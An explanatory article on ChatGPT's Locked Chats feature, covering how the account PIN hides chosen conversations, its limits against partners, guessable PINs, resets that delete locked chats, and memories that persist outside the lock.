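# Locked Chats in ChatGPT: what the PIN protects and what it does not

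## What OpenAI launched in October 2026 and how ChatGPT keeps conversations

Locked Chats is a privacy feature of ChatGPT, the chatbot made by the American company OpenAI. It lets a user move a saved conversation out of the ordinary chat history and lock it behind a four-digit account PIN. On supported phones, the user can unlock it with a face, a fingerprint or the phone's own unlock method instead. OpenAI began releasing the feature on 20 October 2026. *ChatGPT now lets you lock private chats with a PIN* (Tronco, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to the count OpenAI gave at its developer event in September.

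The PIN on a locked chat can stop a curious relative from reading it, but it doesn't stop OpenAI, which already holds the text on its servers, or a court that can order OpenAI to hand it over.

### The launch

OpenAI announced the feature in a short post on X, which McNeal (2026) reproduced in full in *ChatGPT's latest feature will keep your chats shielded from prying eyes*. The post named four plans for individuals (Free, Go, Plus and Pro) and three for companies, universities and other organisations (Business, Enterprise and Edu). Members of these organisations use ChatGPT inside a workspace, an account space that the organisation runs. ChatGPT for Healthcare, a separate version for medical organisations, does not have the feature.

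The lock works in a web browser, in the iPhone and Android apps, and in the new desktop app for macOS and Windows. (OpenAI has had a Linux app in public preview since August, but *Using locked chats in ChatGPT*, the company's help page on the feature, mentions no desktop systems other than macOS and Windows.) On the web and on a desktop computer, locked chats can be opened only with the PIN. Face ID, Touch ID and device unlock work only on mobile devices.

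To lock a conversation, the user opens the three-dot menu, selects "Lock chat" and confirms, creating a PIN if they don't have one yet, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new Locked Chats feature sounds great for privacy* (2026). The conversation then disappears from the regular history, pinned chats and search results, and moves to a "Locked chats" section under "Projects". Users who know their current PIN can change it without losing locked chats, but resetting a forgotten PIN permanently deletes them all.

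According to Tronco, users cannot lock temporary chats, archived chats, group chats, chats that began from a shared link, or chats with scheduled tasks or meeting recordings. They can lock conversations in Chat mode and cloud conversations in Work mode, which handles longer jobs such as preparing documents and presentations. They cannot lock local Work conversations or anything in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Users can talk to ChatGPT aloud in a locked chat on the web or a phone, but not in the desktop app.

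OpenAI announced a staged rollout of locked chats on 20 October, in its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) for individual plans and its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) for organisations. According to the help page, users who cannot find "Lock chat" in the menu may not have the feature yet. OpenAI gave no date for completing the rollout. Its ChatGPT notes list no further change to locked chats through 30 October. The entries for 16 to 19 November in OpenAI's *Release notes* (2026), which cover all the company's products, concern voice models, fixes to the iPhone app, an image classifier and clinical search. As far as those notes show, the October design is still current.

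### What users had asked for

People had been asking for a feature like this on OpenAI's public forum for at least a year and a half. By April 2025, Safieh's *Request* had proposed private chats behind a passcode or Face ID for families who share a device, or even a single ChatGPT account. It gave mental health as an example of what one member might want to keep from the others. Another forum member replied that each person should have their own account, and pointed out that OpenAI's terms forbid sharing one.

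That answer is right about the terms and deals with the shared account, but it helps less with a shared phone. OpenAI has since let users stay signed in to two accounts in the mobile apps and switch between them without signing out, so someone else holding the phone can switch too.

A few weeks later, J.E. asked for a lock in *Please Add a Chat Lock to Protect Important Conversations*. J.E. gave an age of ten (the terms set a minimum of 13) and described an account shared by the whole family, where chats sometimes got deleted or changed by accident. J.E. wanted to stop others from reading or deleting certain chats. This request differs slightly from Safieh's, and it fits poorly with what OpenAI eventually built, because forgetting the PIN is a new way to lose a chat.

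By 2026, the typical request was about someone else briefly using the owner's phone or computer. One user, in *Feature Request*, worried that the other person would see personal conversations in the chat list. In *Private Locked Conversations in ChatGPT*, online by June, another observed that people could already secure the device or the whole app, but not a particular conversation. Geula, in *Feature request*, described handing the phone to a child or a colleague who wants to ask ChatGPT a quick question. The lock screen doesn't protect the chats in that case because the owner has just unlocked the phone.

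The most demanding version, *App Lock / PIN Lock for ChatGPT web and desktop*, was online by May 2026 and called for a lock on the entire interface. It argued that hiding old conversations would not be enough, because anyone at an open session could still learn about the owner by asking ChatGPT what it remembered. OpenAI's Locked Chats instead protects the conversations a user picks and leaves the rest of the app open.

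An OpenAI representative who signed as Sunny replied to Geula with the two workarounds then available. The first was archiving, which takes a chat out of the main sidebar but still lets anyone using the account open it without a code. The second was Temporary Chat, which ChatGPT does not save to the history, so a snooper can't find the conversation there and the owner can't return to it. Sunny conceded that neither was the same as a PIN or a protected folder, and could offer no timeline. In late August OpenAI began letting users save a temporary chat, but saving turns it into a regular chat, visible with the others.

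On 21 August the technology site Android Authority reported that it had found text about locked chats in version 1.2026.230 of ChatGPT's Android app. App files often contain menu text for features that the developer has not switched on. *ChatGPT could soon let you lock chats behind a PIN or fingerprint* (2026) quoted a complete set of questions and answers about the feature, most of which matches what OpenAI released two months later. A chat would stay locked after its owner opened it, until the owner made it a regular chat again. New messages in it could inform ChatGPT's answers in other locked chats but not in regular ones. OpenAI evidently expected people to confuse locked chats with temporary ones, because one of the questions addressed the difference. The August text said users could lock any saved chat, but several kinds of saved chat were excluded at launch.

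### Where a ChatGPT conversation lives

When someone types a question into ChatGPT, it travels over the internet to OpenAI's servers, where the model writes its answer and OpenAI stores both. The phone or laptop mostly displays that stored copy. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI made long conversations load faster on the website by having the page fetch their messages in smaller sections instead of retrieving the whole conversation at once.

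The chat history is the list of saved conversations that a user sees in ChatGPT. It belongs to the account, not the device, so a user who signs in on a new laptop sees the same list. The PIN also belongs to the OpenAI account, whichever workspace the user is in, and a person with two accounts has to set up a PIN for each.

Retention, meaning how long OpenAI keeps a conversation on its servers, is separate from whether the conversation appears in the history. Temporary Chat is the clearest example. The history never lists a temporary conversation, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes, as Tronco notes.

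ChatGPT also uses conversations for Memory, which carries details from them and other sources into new conversations. A user who mentions a peanut allergy in March may get a recipe without peanuts in June. This affects privacy because a detail can remain after its conversation is gone, or appear elsewhere. By default, Temporary Chat neither uses nor creates memories. Since late August, users have also been able to start a personalised temporary chat, which uses their memories but doesn't create new ones.

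ChatGPT's model-improvement setting, labeled "Improve the model for everyone", controls whether OpenAI may use a person's conversations to train its models. According to OpenAI, the setting is on by default for teenagers whose accounts a parent has linked through the parental controls. Temporary chats are not used for training as long as they remain temporary. The setting applies to a locked chat just as it did before the user locked it.

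The last term is end-to-end encryption. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. A company can encrypt everything it stores and still read all of it if it holds the keys. With end-to-end encryption, which messaging apps such as Signal use, only the people communicating hold the keys, so the company that carries their messages cannot read them. OpenAI says that locking a chat creates neither end-to-end encryption nor "a separate encrypted vault".

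### Who might see a conversation

Someone at the device needs no password or technical skill to read the owner's ChatGPT conversations, because the owner has already signed in. That person may be a child borrowing a phone, a partner at the family computer or a colleague looking at a shared screen.

An intruder with a stolen password can sign in from anywhere and see the same history as the owner. *ChatGPT Business* (2026), OpenAI's change log for its Business plan, lists a page of active sessions, added in June, where users can look for devices they do not recognise and sign them out. This page is not available for accounts linked to an organisation's single sign-on. A log of recent sign-ins and changes to security settings followed in September. Both help only if the owner checks them, and by then the intruder may have read a lot of the history.

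An employer or university with an Enterprise or Edu workspace can obtain logs of its members' conversations in that workspace through OpenAI's Compliance Platform. OpenAI stated on launch day that locked chats remain in those logs.

OpenAI has to process a user's messages to answer them, and it then stores them under its own retention rules. A court that can order OpenAI to produce what is on its servers does not need the user's phone or PIN.

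According to its help page, OpenAI designed the lock to hide delicate chats from other people "when you share your screen or use a shared device", which is very nearly what Safieh and Geula had asked for. TechRadar likewise described it as protection against a friend or family member stumbling on something. The help page also lists what locking leaves unchanged, and the list covers three of the other parties fairly closely. Retention and model improvement concern OpenAI, workspace policies concern the employer, and legal obligations can give a court access. The page does not mention an intruder with a stolen password, who would still have to get past the four-digit PIN.

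## Someone else looks at your screen or holds your phone

The lock works well against a relative who borrows an unlocked phone, as long as the owner closed the locked chats first. It works much less well against a partner who knows the phone's passcode or can insist on seeing the locked chats.

Suppose Nora has asked ChatGPT what her biopsy result means. The next morning her brother wants to borrow her phone to ask ChatGPT for a recipe.

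### Locking the chat about the biopsy

ChatGPT gives saved conversations a title, and Nora's is "Understanding biopsy results". Her brother could read that in the sidebar without opening anything. To hide the chat, Nora opens the three-dot menu beside it, taps "Lock chat", taps "Lock chat" again to confirm, and enters her four-digit PIN. The chat disappears from her history, and from her pinned chats if she had pinned it. Searching for "biopsy" no longer finds it. Other chats in which she mentioned the biopsy still appear, because she has locked only this one.

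The News International's *ChatGPT Locked Chats* (2026) warns that a locked chat's title can linger for a little while in search and on other devices where ChatGPT is running. This matters more for a shared screen than for a borrowed phone. If Nora locks the chat on her phone two minutes before presenting from her laptop, she should check that the title is gone from the laptop's sidebar before she starts.

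To read the conversation again, she goes to Projects > Locked chats and enters the PIN, or uses her face, her fingerprint or the phone's unlock method. ChatGPT then shows her the titles of her locked chats and she picks one. Since one PIN covers the whole account, she can't open the section to show her brother one chat without also showing him the titles of the others.

A chat stays locked and out of the history after Nora opens it, until she makes it a regular chat again, as described in the app text from August. It then returns to her other conversations, although search may take some time to find it.

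### How long a locked chat stays open

The News International reports that on a phone, access ends one minute after the owner leaves the Locked chats section or the app. Suppose Nora is rereading a locked chat when her brother asks for the phone. If she switches to a new conversation and hands it to him ten seconds later, he could open Projects > Locked chats without a PIN for another fifty seconds. If she hands it over with the locked chat still on the screen, the minute hasn't started yet.

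She can avoid this by tapping "Lock now", which hides the titles and closes the chats immediately. The same article gives no time limit for the website or the desktop app, so "Lock now" is worth using every time on a family computer.

A minute is a reasonable compromise for someone who leaves the app to check a text message and comes straight back, but some users wanted a stricter lock. In *App Lock / PIN Lock for ChatGPT web and desktop*, one asked for a lock that would engage whenever the app returned to the foreground, or after a period of inactivity the user could set.

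### Chats that users cannot lock

Nora could lock her chat because it was an ordinary saved conversation. If it had been a temporary chat, she would have to save it first and should then be able to lock it. If she had archived it, she would have to unarchive it first. Before the lock existed, someone replying to Geula on a forum suggested archiving as a workaround.

She has no such workaround for some other kinds of chat. She cannot lock a group chat, a chat that began from a shared link, or one that contains a meeting recording. She also cannot lock a chat with a scheduled task, which is the restriction most likely to affect someone in her position. If she asked ChatGPT in the same conversation to remind her about the follow-up appointment, the reminder may prevent her from locking it. It would be safer to set the reminder in a separate chat and word it so that it reveals nothing private.

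Tronco gives the fullest list of exclusions, which also includes Codex and local Work conversations, but reports no reasons for them and says there are others. The simplest way to check a chat is to open its menu and look for "Lock chat", although during the rollout a missing option could also mean that the account doesn't have the feature yet.

### How often people look through each other's phones

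Nora's brother only wanted a recipe, but some people pick up someone else's phone to look through it, and researchers have tried to count them.

People don't like to admit looking through someone else's phone, so *Snooping on Mobile Phones* (Diogo Marques and colleagues, 2016) used a list experiment. Two groups of participants read a list of statements and reported only how many were true of them. The second group's list had one more statement, about having looked through someone else's phone without permission in the past year. Nobody had to confess to snooping, but the difference between the groups' averages shows how common it was. If the first group averaged 2.00 true statements and the second averaged 2.31 (numbers invented for illustration), about 31% of people had snooped.

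The researchers estimated that 31% of people in the online pool they recruited from had snooped on someone else's phone. After they weighted the results to match the US population, the estimate was about one adult in five. Young people and smartphone owners snooped more than others. In a follow-up study, people who used their own phones more for personal purposes were also more likely to snoop, and the researchers thought the habit might spread as smartphone ownership grew. These estimates count people who snooped, so they don't measure how many owners had someone go through their phone.

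*Dating and Relationships in the Digital Age* (Emily Vogels and Monica Anderson, 2020) gives more recent figures for couples, from a survey the Pew Research Center ran in October 2019. In that survey, 34% of American adults with a partner said they had looked through that partner's phone without the partner knowing (42% of women and 25% of men). The true figures are probably higher, since Pew asked the question directly and some people who had done it will have denied it.

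Both surveys predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so neither measures how often a snooper opens a chatbot instead of messages or photos. But they show that phone owners have reason to worry about people close to them, and that the worry extends beyond a few unhappy households.

Pew also found that three quarters of partnered adults had given their partner the password to their phone. OpenAI lists "device unlock method" separately from Face ID and Touch ID, so the term presumably means the phone's passcode or pattern. On a phone that accepts the passcode, a partner who knows it can open locked chats without the account PIN. The PIN is still the only way to open those chats on the website and in the desktop app, but a partner is likely to pick up the phone.

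### When a partner demands to see

A lock protects its owner only if they are free to refuse to open it. For *A Stalker's Paradise* (2018), Diana Freed and colleagues spoke to 89 people, both survivors of abuse and professionals who work with them, about how abusive partners use technology. The study was qualitative, so it can't show how common each tactic is, but it describes the tactics well. Many abusers needed no technical skill. They used the ordinary screens and menus of a phone or account they could already get into, and some got in by forcing the victim to hand over a password. The researchers called this kind of attacker a "UI-bound adversary", meaning someone limited to the normal user interface.

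Locked Chats adds a barrier in the user interface, so it should stop an attacker who can only use that interface and has neither the PIN nor the passcode. It does not stop someone who can make the victim type the PIN or look at the phone for a face scan.

It could even make things worse. OpenAI warns that the sidebar may show the "Locked chats" entry while the titles are hidden. Nora's brother may not notice or care, but a jealous partner who sees it learns that there is probably something to ask about. The entry would give nothing away if ChatGPT also showed it to people who have never locked a chat, but OpenAI's wording doesn't make clear whether it does.

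*Vulnerability & Blame* (2019), a later study by Marques and colleagues, suggests why the entry could cause trouble even in an ordinary relationship. It draws on 102 written accounts of someone going through the phone of a person they knew, each told by either the one who looked or the phone's owner. Participants often treated trust as something a person proves by staying exposed, for instance by leaving a phone where the other could look at it. By that standard, a locked section looks like a refusal to trust, whether it holds a chat about a biopsy or one about leaving the relationship.

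WhatsApp has dealt with this problem better. Its Chat Lock, introduced in May 2023, moves a conversation into a "Locked chats" folder that opens with the phone's unlock method. At first, it had the two weaknesses just described, because the folder was visible and anyone with the phone's passcode could open it. In November 2023, WhatsApp added a secret code, which can differ from the phone's passcode, and a setting that removes the folder from the chat list. Typing the code into the search bar brings it back.

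With that setting on, someone scrolling through WhatsApp sees no folder to ask about. A suspicious partner may still know that the setting exists and demand the code, and a person with no hidden folder can't prove it. Even so, the setting would make ChatGPT safer for the people most at risk from a visible lock. ChatGPT already has a search box, so OpenAI could add the same setting. Until it does, someone who fears a partner's reaction may be safer using a device the partner can't reach, or deleting the conversation, than locking it.

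### Locking the whole app, or keeping a second account

Users on OpenAI's forum disagreed about whether they could already lock the whole of ChatGPT. *Private Locked Conversations in ChatGPT* assumed they could. In *App Lock / PIN Lock for ChatGPT web and desktop*, a user complained that anyone holding an unlocked phone could open the entire account, and that ChatGPT had no automatic log-off. The user also pointed out that multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at sign-in, does not help once the owner has signed in.

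The phone's operating system may offer a lock that the app lacks. Since iOS 18, released in September 2024, iPhone owners can require Face ID, Touch ID or the passcode before an app opens, and can hide some apps from the home screen. Android 15 introduced a similar "private space" for apps.

Locking the app is the better choice for someone whose relatives have no reason to use ChatGPT. It covers every conversation, including the kinds that Locked Chats excludes, and it keeps a stranger from asking ChatGPT what it remembers about the owner. It fails in Nora's case because her brother wants to use ChatGPT, and once she opens the app for him, he can see all her regular chats. Her regular chats are also exposed when she presents ChatGPT on a shared screen. Against a partner who knows the passcode, locking the app works no better than Locked Chats.

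A second account keeps more information separate than a locked chat does. According to OpenAI's *Using multiple ChatGPT accounts on web and mobile*, each account has its own chats, files, memory, settings and subscriptions. If Nora had discussed the biopsy only in a second account, the account her brother borrows would have nothing about it in its history or Memory. Locking the chat doesn't guarantee this, because ChatGPT may still use what it learned from the chat before she locked it.

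A second account protects Nora's private chats less if she stays signed in to it on her phone. Account switching, which OpenAI began rolling out in the iPhone and Android apps on 30 October 2026, lets anyone holding the phone open the other account in a few taps, under Settings > Switch account. To keep the accounts separate, she would need to sign out of the private one before lending the phone, or lock the sensitive chats inside it with that account's own PIN. If she has a paid plan, it doesn't carry over to the other account, so she would have to pay twice or use the free version for her private questions.

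For most people in Nora's position, locking the chat is less trouble than either alternative. It takes a few seconds, and her brother can still get his recipe.

### Teenagers and their parents

Teenagers probably have Locked Chats too. OpenAI announced it for individual plans without mentioning an age limit, while the same release notes limit two other features to users aged 18 and older. These are dots, OpenAI's always-on agents, and a Codex feature that suggests the user's next message. This evidence is indirect, and OpenAI did not mention parental controls in the launch entry.

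To use those controls, a parent and a teenager link their separate accounts. The parent can then change some of the teenager's settings and set quiet hours when the teenager can't use ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* states that the parent cannot use the controls to read or monitor the teenager's conversations. Locking a chat therefore takes no access away from a parent who relies on them.

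In limited situations, OpenAI may send a teenager's parent a safety notification with only the information needed to help keep the teenager safe. Locking a chat may not prevent this, since OpenAI says that a lock does not override its safety requirements.

The lock makes a difference when a parent picks up the teenager's phone and starts to read. The parent faces the same PIN as a sibling would, but may know the phone's passcode from setting it up. A parent can also tell the teenager to open a locked chat. Either of them can unlink their accounts at any time, but that doesn't change who can open a chat on the phone.

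## The PIN is guessed or forgotten

A random four-digit PIN will keep out anyone who gets only a few guesses. Many people pick one that is much easier to guess because they want to be sure of remembering it. They have good reason to worry about forgetting the PIN for locked chats, since resetting it deletes all of those chats.

### Random PINs and the PINs people choose

There are 10,000 four-digit codes, from 0000 to 9999. If Nora picks one at random and her brother tries k different codes, he has a k/10,000 chance of finding hers. Ten guesses give him one chance in a thousand.

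His chances are much better if she chose her PIN the way many people do. In 2011 the app developer Daniel Amitay published a count of about 204,000 codes that people had used to lock a camera app on their iPhones. The ten most common made up 15% of them, and included 1234, 0000, 2580 (a straight line down the keypad) and 5683, which spells "love". If she chose her PIN the same way, trying the ten most common codes would work about one time in seven.

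People may not have taken much care over a code for a camera app. For *This PIN Can Be Easily Guessed* (2020), Philipp Markert and colleagues had 1,220 people choose a PIN on their own smartphones, as if for unlocking the phone; 851 chose a four-digit PIN and 369 a six-digit one. The researchers then simulated an attacker who tried the most popular codes first, based on earlier collections of PINs and passwords. The table compares the attacker's approximate success rate with the chance of guessing a random PIN.

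| | 10 guesses | 30 guesses | 100 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random four-digit PIN | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% |
| Four-digit PIN chosen by a participant | 5% | 8% | 16% |
| Six-digit PIN chosen by a participant | 7% | 9% | 13% |

If Nora chose her PIN the way these participants did, her brother would have about a one in twenty chance of guessing it in ten tries. That is probably a better estimate than Amitay's one in seven, because someone locking a chat about a biopsy has a reason to think about the code. Neither figure comes from ChatGPT users, though.

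Both figures also apply only to an attacker who knows nothing about the owner, but her brother knows her birthday. In *A Birthday Present Every Eleven Wallets?*, a 2012 study of bank PINs, Joseph Bonneau, Sören Preibusch and Ross Anderson combined a survey of more than 1,100 bank customers with a statistical model built from two large collections of four-digit codes, one of them Amitay's. They estimated that a thief with six guesses would find a customer's PIN less than 2% of the time, or about 9% of the time if the thief also knew the customer's date of birth. Nearly a quarter of the customers had based their PIN on a date, and almost a third of those had used their own birthday.

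The thief in that study had to find the victim's date of birth on a driving licence in the stolen wallet, but Nora's brother already knows hers. If she was born on 14 March 1991, he can try 1403, 0314, 1991, 0391 and 1491, and still have five of his ten guesses left for their parents' birthdays and her children's.

About a quarter of the bank customers had kept the random PIN their bank gave them, which protected them from this kind of guessing. ChatGPT asks each user to make up a PIN, so Nora gets a random one only if she generates it herself.

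### How many guesses OpenAI allows

Adding two digits to the PIN would do little to stop Nora's brother. In Markert's experiment, six-digit PINs were no safer than four-digit ones against ten guesses, and only slightly safer against a hundred. People who have to choose six digits tend to choose 123456, or a full date instead of part of one. Cutting the guesses from a hundred to ten, however, reduced the attacker's success rate against four-digit PINs from 16% to 5%.

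The number of digits matters more if there is no limit on guesses. At five seconds a guess, someone typing by hand could try all 10,000 four-digit codes in just under 14 hours, and all the six-digit ones in 58 days. But few snoopers would need to try every code, and a hundred guesses take just over eight minutes. An intruder signed in from another computer might also be able to write a program to do the typing.

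OpenAI does not appear to have published how many wrong PIN attempts ChatGPT allows, or whether it makes people wait between them. There is probably some limit. The PIN belongs to the account, so OpenAI could count wrong guesses across all of the owner's devices. Without a published figure, a user can't tell whether someone could make ten guesses or thousands, so a random PIN is the safest choice.

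Before the launch, Geula proposed that ChatGPT make people wait longer after repeated wrong attempts and optionally notify the account's owner. This would work better than permanently closing the locked chats after ten wrong attempts, which would let anyone holding the phone shut Nora out by entering wrong PINs. Nora would also learn from a notification that someone had tried to get in, which matters if that person is likely to try again.

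OpenAI could also refuse the most popular codes. Bonneau and his co-authors recommended this to banks and estimated that it would reduce a thief's success from one stolen wallet in 11 to one in 18. Blocking popular codes helps less against someone who knows the owner, because a bank can't put every customer's birthday on a list. A short list does little even against strangers. Markert's team found that Apple's iPhone warnings about 274 four-digit codes made almost no difference when the attacker had few guesses, because people who avoided those codes chose the next most obvious ones. The team suggested blocking roughly 1,000 PINs, about a tenth of all possible codes.

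In a browser, access to a locked chat ends when someone reloads the page or closes the tab, according to WinFuture's *ChatGPT* (2026). If Nora reads a locked chat on a family computer and leaves the tab open, the next person at the computer may be able to read it without guessing the PIN.

### Using a face, a fingerprint or the phone's passcode

On a phone, Nora can use her face or fingerprint instead of typing the PIN where someone could watch her. But her brother can still try to guess the PIN, which is no harder than before. Because either method unlocks the chats, they are only as safe as the one that is easier to get past.

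Device unlock is the riskier addition, because it may let in a partner who knows the phone's passcode. Turning on only Face ID or Touch ID may not prevent this. An iPhone app can require a face or fingerprint, or it can accept the phone's passcode when the scan fails, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have said which ChatGPT does. Someone with the passcode can also add their own fingerprint in the phone's settings. Many banking apps detect a new fingerprint and ask for the app's own password again, but it isn't clear whether ChatGPT does.

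WinFuture describes phone unlocking as something users can turn on after they create the PIN, which suggests it is optional. Someone whose partner knows their phone passcode should leave it off and should not reuse the passcode as the PIN.

Unlocking with a face also makes the PIN easier to forget. If Nora always opens her locked chats that way, she never practises the PIN, and she may have forgotten it when she first opens them on a laptop, perhaps months later, and needs it.

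### What a reset deletes

A user who remembers the PIN can change it under Settings > Security and login > Account PIN. According to The News International, ChatGPT asks for the current PIN and then a new one. Nothing is lost, so Nora can change her PIN whenever she thinks someone has watched her type it.

If she has forgotten the PIN, she has to choose "Reset PIN" in the same place. This deletes every locked chat, including any she wanted to keep, because one PIN covers them all. It also deletes whatever ChatGPT remembered only within locked chats, along with files and other content that only the old PIN protected, such as a scan of the biopsy report she had uploaded to a locked chat. Her regular chats stay as they were.

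OpenAI warns that users cannot undo the deletion and that its support staff cannot recover anything. Tronco reports that the people who run a workspace can't reset a member's PIN or unlock the member's chats either. A student who forgets the PIN on a university account therefore can't get the chats back through the IT department, even though the university may be able to obtain a log of the same conversations. The deletion clears the chats from the user's account, but OpenAI's normal retention rules and legal obligations determine when they leave its servers.

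Someone who has forgotten the PIN but can still open locked chats with a face or fingerprint may be able to save them before a reset. Opening each chat and choosing "Unlock chat" (just "Unlock" on an iPhone) returns it to the regular history. A reset should then leave it alone, and its owner can lock it again under the new PIN. WinFuture's description of unlocking includes a confirmation but no PIN. OpenAI hasn't described this as a way to rescue chats, so it would be sensible to copy the important text first. Unlocking also wouldn't save what ChatGPT had remembered only within locked chats, since it doesn't move those memories into regular Memory.

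### Why a reset deletes the chats

OpenAI warns users that resetting the PIN deletes their locked chats, but the warning doesn't explain why. The most likely reason is that keeping the chats would defeat the lock. Nora's brother could pick up her unlocked phone, choose "Reset PIN", set his own PIN and read about the biopsy.

However, someone who can't guess the PIN but can complete a reset may be able to delete every locked chat in a minute or two, out of spite or by tapping through a warning without reading it. If a conversation is embarrassing, losing it is better than having it read. But for a person who has used ChatGPT to keep a dated record of a partner's threats, losing the record could be worse than the partner reading it. J.E., who had asked OpenAI for a lock to stop family members deleting chats, would still have this problem.

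How easily someone else could reset the PIN depends on the identity check that comes first. WinFuture reports that there is one, but not what it involves. If ChatGPT asks for the account password, a borrower who doesn't know it can't finish the reset. If it emails a code, the check would do little on a phone where the owner's email is open. If it accepts the phone's passcode, a partner who knows the passcode would pass. If OpenAI published what the check involves, people with something to lose could decide whether to rely on the lock.

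OpenAI can still read the chats, so encryption doesn't force it to delete them and it could choose a different rule. If only the user held the key, losing it would make the chats permanently unreadable.

Apple's Notes app handles this differently for notes locked with a separate password. A user who forgets the password can set a new one, but it applies only to notes locked from then on. The old notes stay locked unless the user remembers the old password. The same rule in ChatGPT would keep Nora's brother out just as well, and he couldn't destroy anything by resetting the PIN. Some people would be left with chats they can never open, but they could delete them. WhatsApp is closer to OpenAI's approach. People who forget the secret code for its locked chats have to clear the messages to get past it. The other person in each conversation usually still has a copy, whereas nobody else in Nora's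 family has a copy of what she asked ChatGPT.

The deletion rule also makes guessing easier indirectly, because users who would lose their chats if they forgot a random PIN may choose a birthday instead. Bank customers have less reason to do this, since they can replace a forgotten PIN and still have their money. A user who keeps a random PIN in a password manager doesn't have to remember it, but this only helps if the person Nora is worried about can't open the password manager too.

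### Keeping a copy

It is safer to save a copy of any important chat outside ChatGPT before locking it. The export tool in ChatGPT's data controls prepares a file of the user's conversations and sends a download link. It is unclear whether that file includes locked chats.

If exports leave out locked chats, someone who downloads a backup every month may discover after a reset that their most important conversations were never saved. If exports include them, someone using the open account might be able to request one and read the locked chats without a PIN, if they could also open the download link. Users can check whether locked chats are included by requesting an export and searching it for a phrase from one.

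For one or two conversations, it is easier to open the chat and copy the text into a document. WinFuture notes that users can't share a chat while it is locked, so a share link is not an alternative. The PIN doesn't protect the copy either, so Nora would need to keep it somewhere her brother won't look, such as an encrypted folder or a locked note.

### When the intruder is somewhere else

An intruder who signs in with Nora's stolen password would still need the PIN to read her locked chats, but could try to guess it, or try to reset it and destroy the chats. The best protection is to stop the intruder from signing in. OpenAI introduced stronger defences against such sign-ins six months before it introduced Locked Chats.

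OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (30 April 2026) describes an optional setting for people at higher risk of attack, such as journalists, elected officials and political dissidents. It requires a passkey or a physical security key instead of a password. A passkey is a digital credential, stored on a device or a security key, that proves who the user is. It works only with the genuine site, so a fake login page can't collect it as it could a password. The setting also shortens sign-in sessions, alerts the owner to new logins and keeps the account's conversations out of model training.

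Recovery is stricter too. The setting turns off account recovery by email and text message, because an intruder who has taken over someone's email can often use it to reset other passwords. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security*, users need at least two secure ways to sign in, one of which must work across devices, and they must save a set of recovery keys. Each key works once, and OpenAI waits 48 hours after a user enters one before unlocking the account. A user who loses every sign-in method and all the keys may lose the whole account, and OpenAI's support staff can't restore routine access.

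This is a harsher version of the trade-off in Locked Chats, since an entire account is at stake, but careful users can store a recovery key, which Locked Chats doesn't seem to offer. A recovery key for the PIN would let users who forgot it get back into their chats, and it would make the chats easier for other people to open only if they found the key.

Advanced Account Security won't do much to stop Nora's brother, because he uses a phone on which she has already signed in. The setting's shorter sessions help only if hers ends before he picks up the phone. A partner who knows the phone's passcode may get further, because OpenAI lists a device PIN as one way to protect a passkey. The setting is also unavailable for enterprise-managed accounts and may be unavailable for some accounts linked to other workspaces.

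People who don't want to risk losing their account can use ordinary multi-factor authentication instead. OpenAI's *Managing multi-factor authentication (MFA)* lists several options, including an authenticator app that produces one-time codes. A stolen password alone is then not enough to sign in, but a fake login page can still trick the owner into typing the code too.

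## Memories, files and links that stay outside the lock

The PIN on a locked chat does not protect anything ChatGPT remembered from the chat before it was locked, or any link to the chat that the user had already shared.

### A pregnancy, from Monday to Wednesday

Suppose Leah is pregnant and hasn't told her family. On Monday she mentions it to ChatGPT while asking what she can safely eat. On Tuesday she locks the chat. On Wednesday she goes back to it and adds that she is having twins.

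Leah's chat was still a regular one on Monday, so ChatGPT could remember the pregnancy and use it in other regular chats. Locking the chat on Tuesday doesn't make ChatGPT forget, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. If Leah's mother borrows the laptop on Thursday and asks for a good place for Sunday lunch, ChatGPT might rule out a sushi restaurant and explain why. It can also use what it remembers, such as someone's diet, to word a web search.

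Messages sent while a chat is locked, such as Leah's news on Wednesday, don't personalise regular chats. Tronco reports that they can inform other locked chats, so if Leah asks about prams in a second locked chat, ChatGPT may suggest a double pram.

ChatGPT may not have remembered Monday's message. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user explicitly asks, but also warns that sensitive information can appear in Memory if a user shares it. ChatGPT might treat a request for meals without raw fish or soft cheese as an ordinary food preference and remember it, and Leah's mother could still guess what it meant.

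The lock also keeps corrections out of regular Memory. If Leah later writes in the locked chat that she has miscarried, ChatGPT won't take that into account in her regular chats and may go on treating her as pregnant. To prevent this, she would have to correct or delete the earlier memory herself.

Opening a locked chat with the PIN doesn't change any of this, but choosing "Unlock chat" does, because it makes the chat a regular one again. ChatGPT may then use the whole conversation, including the twins, for regular Memory. This is a drawback of unlocking chats to save them before a PIN reset. Anyone who does this should turn Memory off first and lock the chats again before turning it back on.

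### Locked chats also use regular Memory

The text about memory that Android Authority found in the app in August could be confusing. One answer said that locked chats could use what ChatGPT remembered from both regular and locked chats. Another said that locked chats "create memories separate from your general memory", which could suggest that the two kinds of memory never mix.

ChatGPT keeps what it learns in a locked chat separate, but according to OpenAI's current Memory page, locked chats can still use relevant information from regular Memory. If Leah mentions a nut allergy in a regular chat, ChatGPT can take it into account when she asks about pregnancy diets in a locked one.

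The page is less clear about whether ChatGPT can first remember the pregnancy from Monday's message after the user has locked the chat. The rule that protects regular chats covers only "new messages sent while a chat is locked", and Monday's message was sent before the lock. However, OpenAI's list of places to look for remembered information includes regular and archived chats but not locked ones. This suggests that ChatGPT stops using a chat for regular Memory once the user locks it, but OpenAI doesn't promise that.

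### Finding and deleting the earlier memory

Leah can check what ChatGPT remembers under Settings > Personalization > Memory. Depending on her account, she will find either a summary that ChatGPT keeps updating or an older list of individual saved memories. She can delete mentions of the pregnancy from either. The summary leaves some things out, though, so ChatGPT may still remember the pregnancy even if the summary doesn't mention it.

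She can also ask ChatGPT what it remembers about her. In a regular chat, the answer may put a mention of the pregnancy back in her chat history. Asking in a personalised temporary chat avoids that.

When ChatGPT uses something personal in an answer, a "Sources" button may appear below the answer to show which past chat, file or email the detail came from. This may help Leah track down a memory she can't find in settings, although Sources doesn't always show everything that shaped an answer. It could also show her mother where the remark about sushi came from.

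If Leah chooses "Don't mention this again", ChatGPT will be less likely to bring the subject up, but the information stays where it was.

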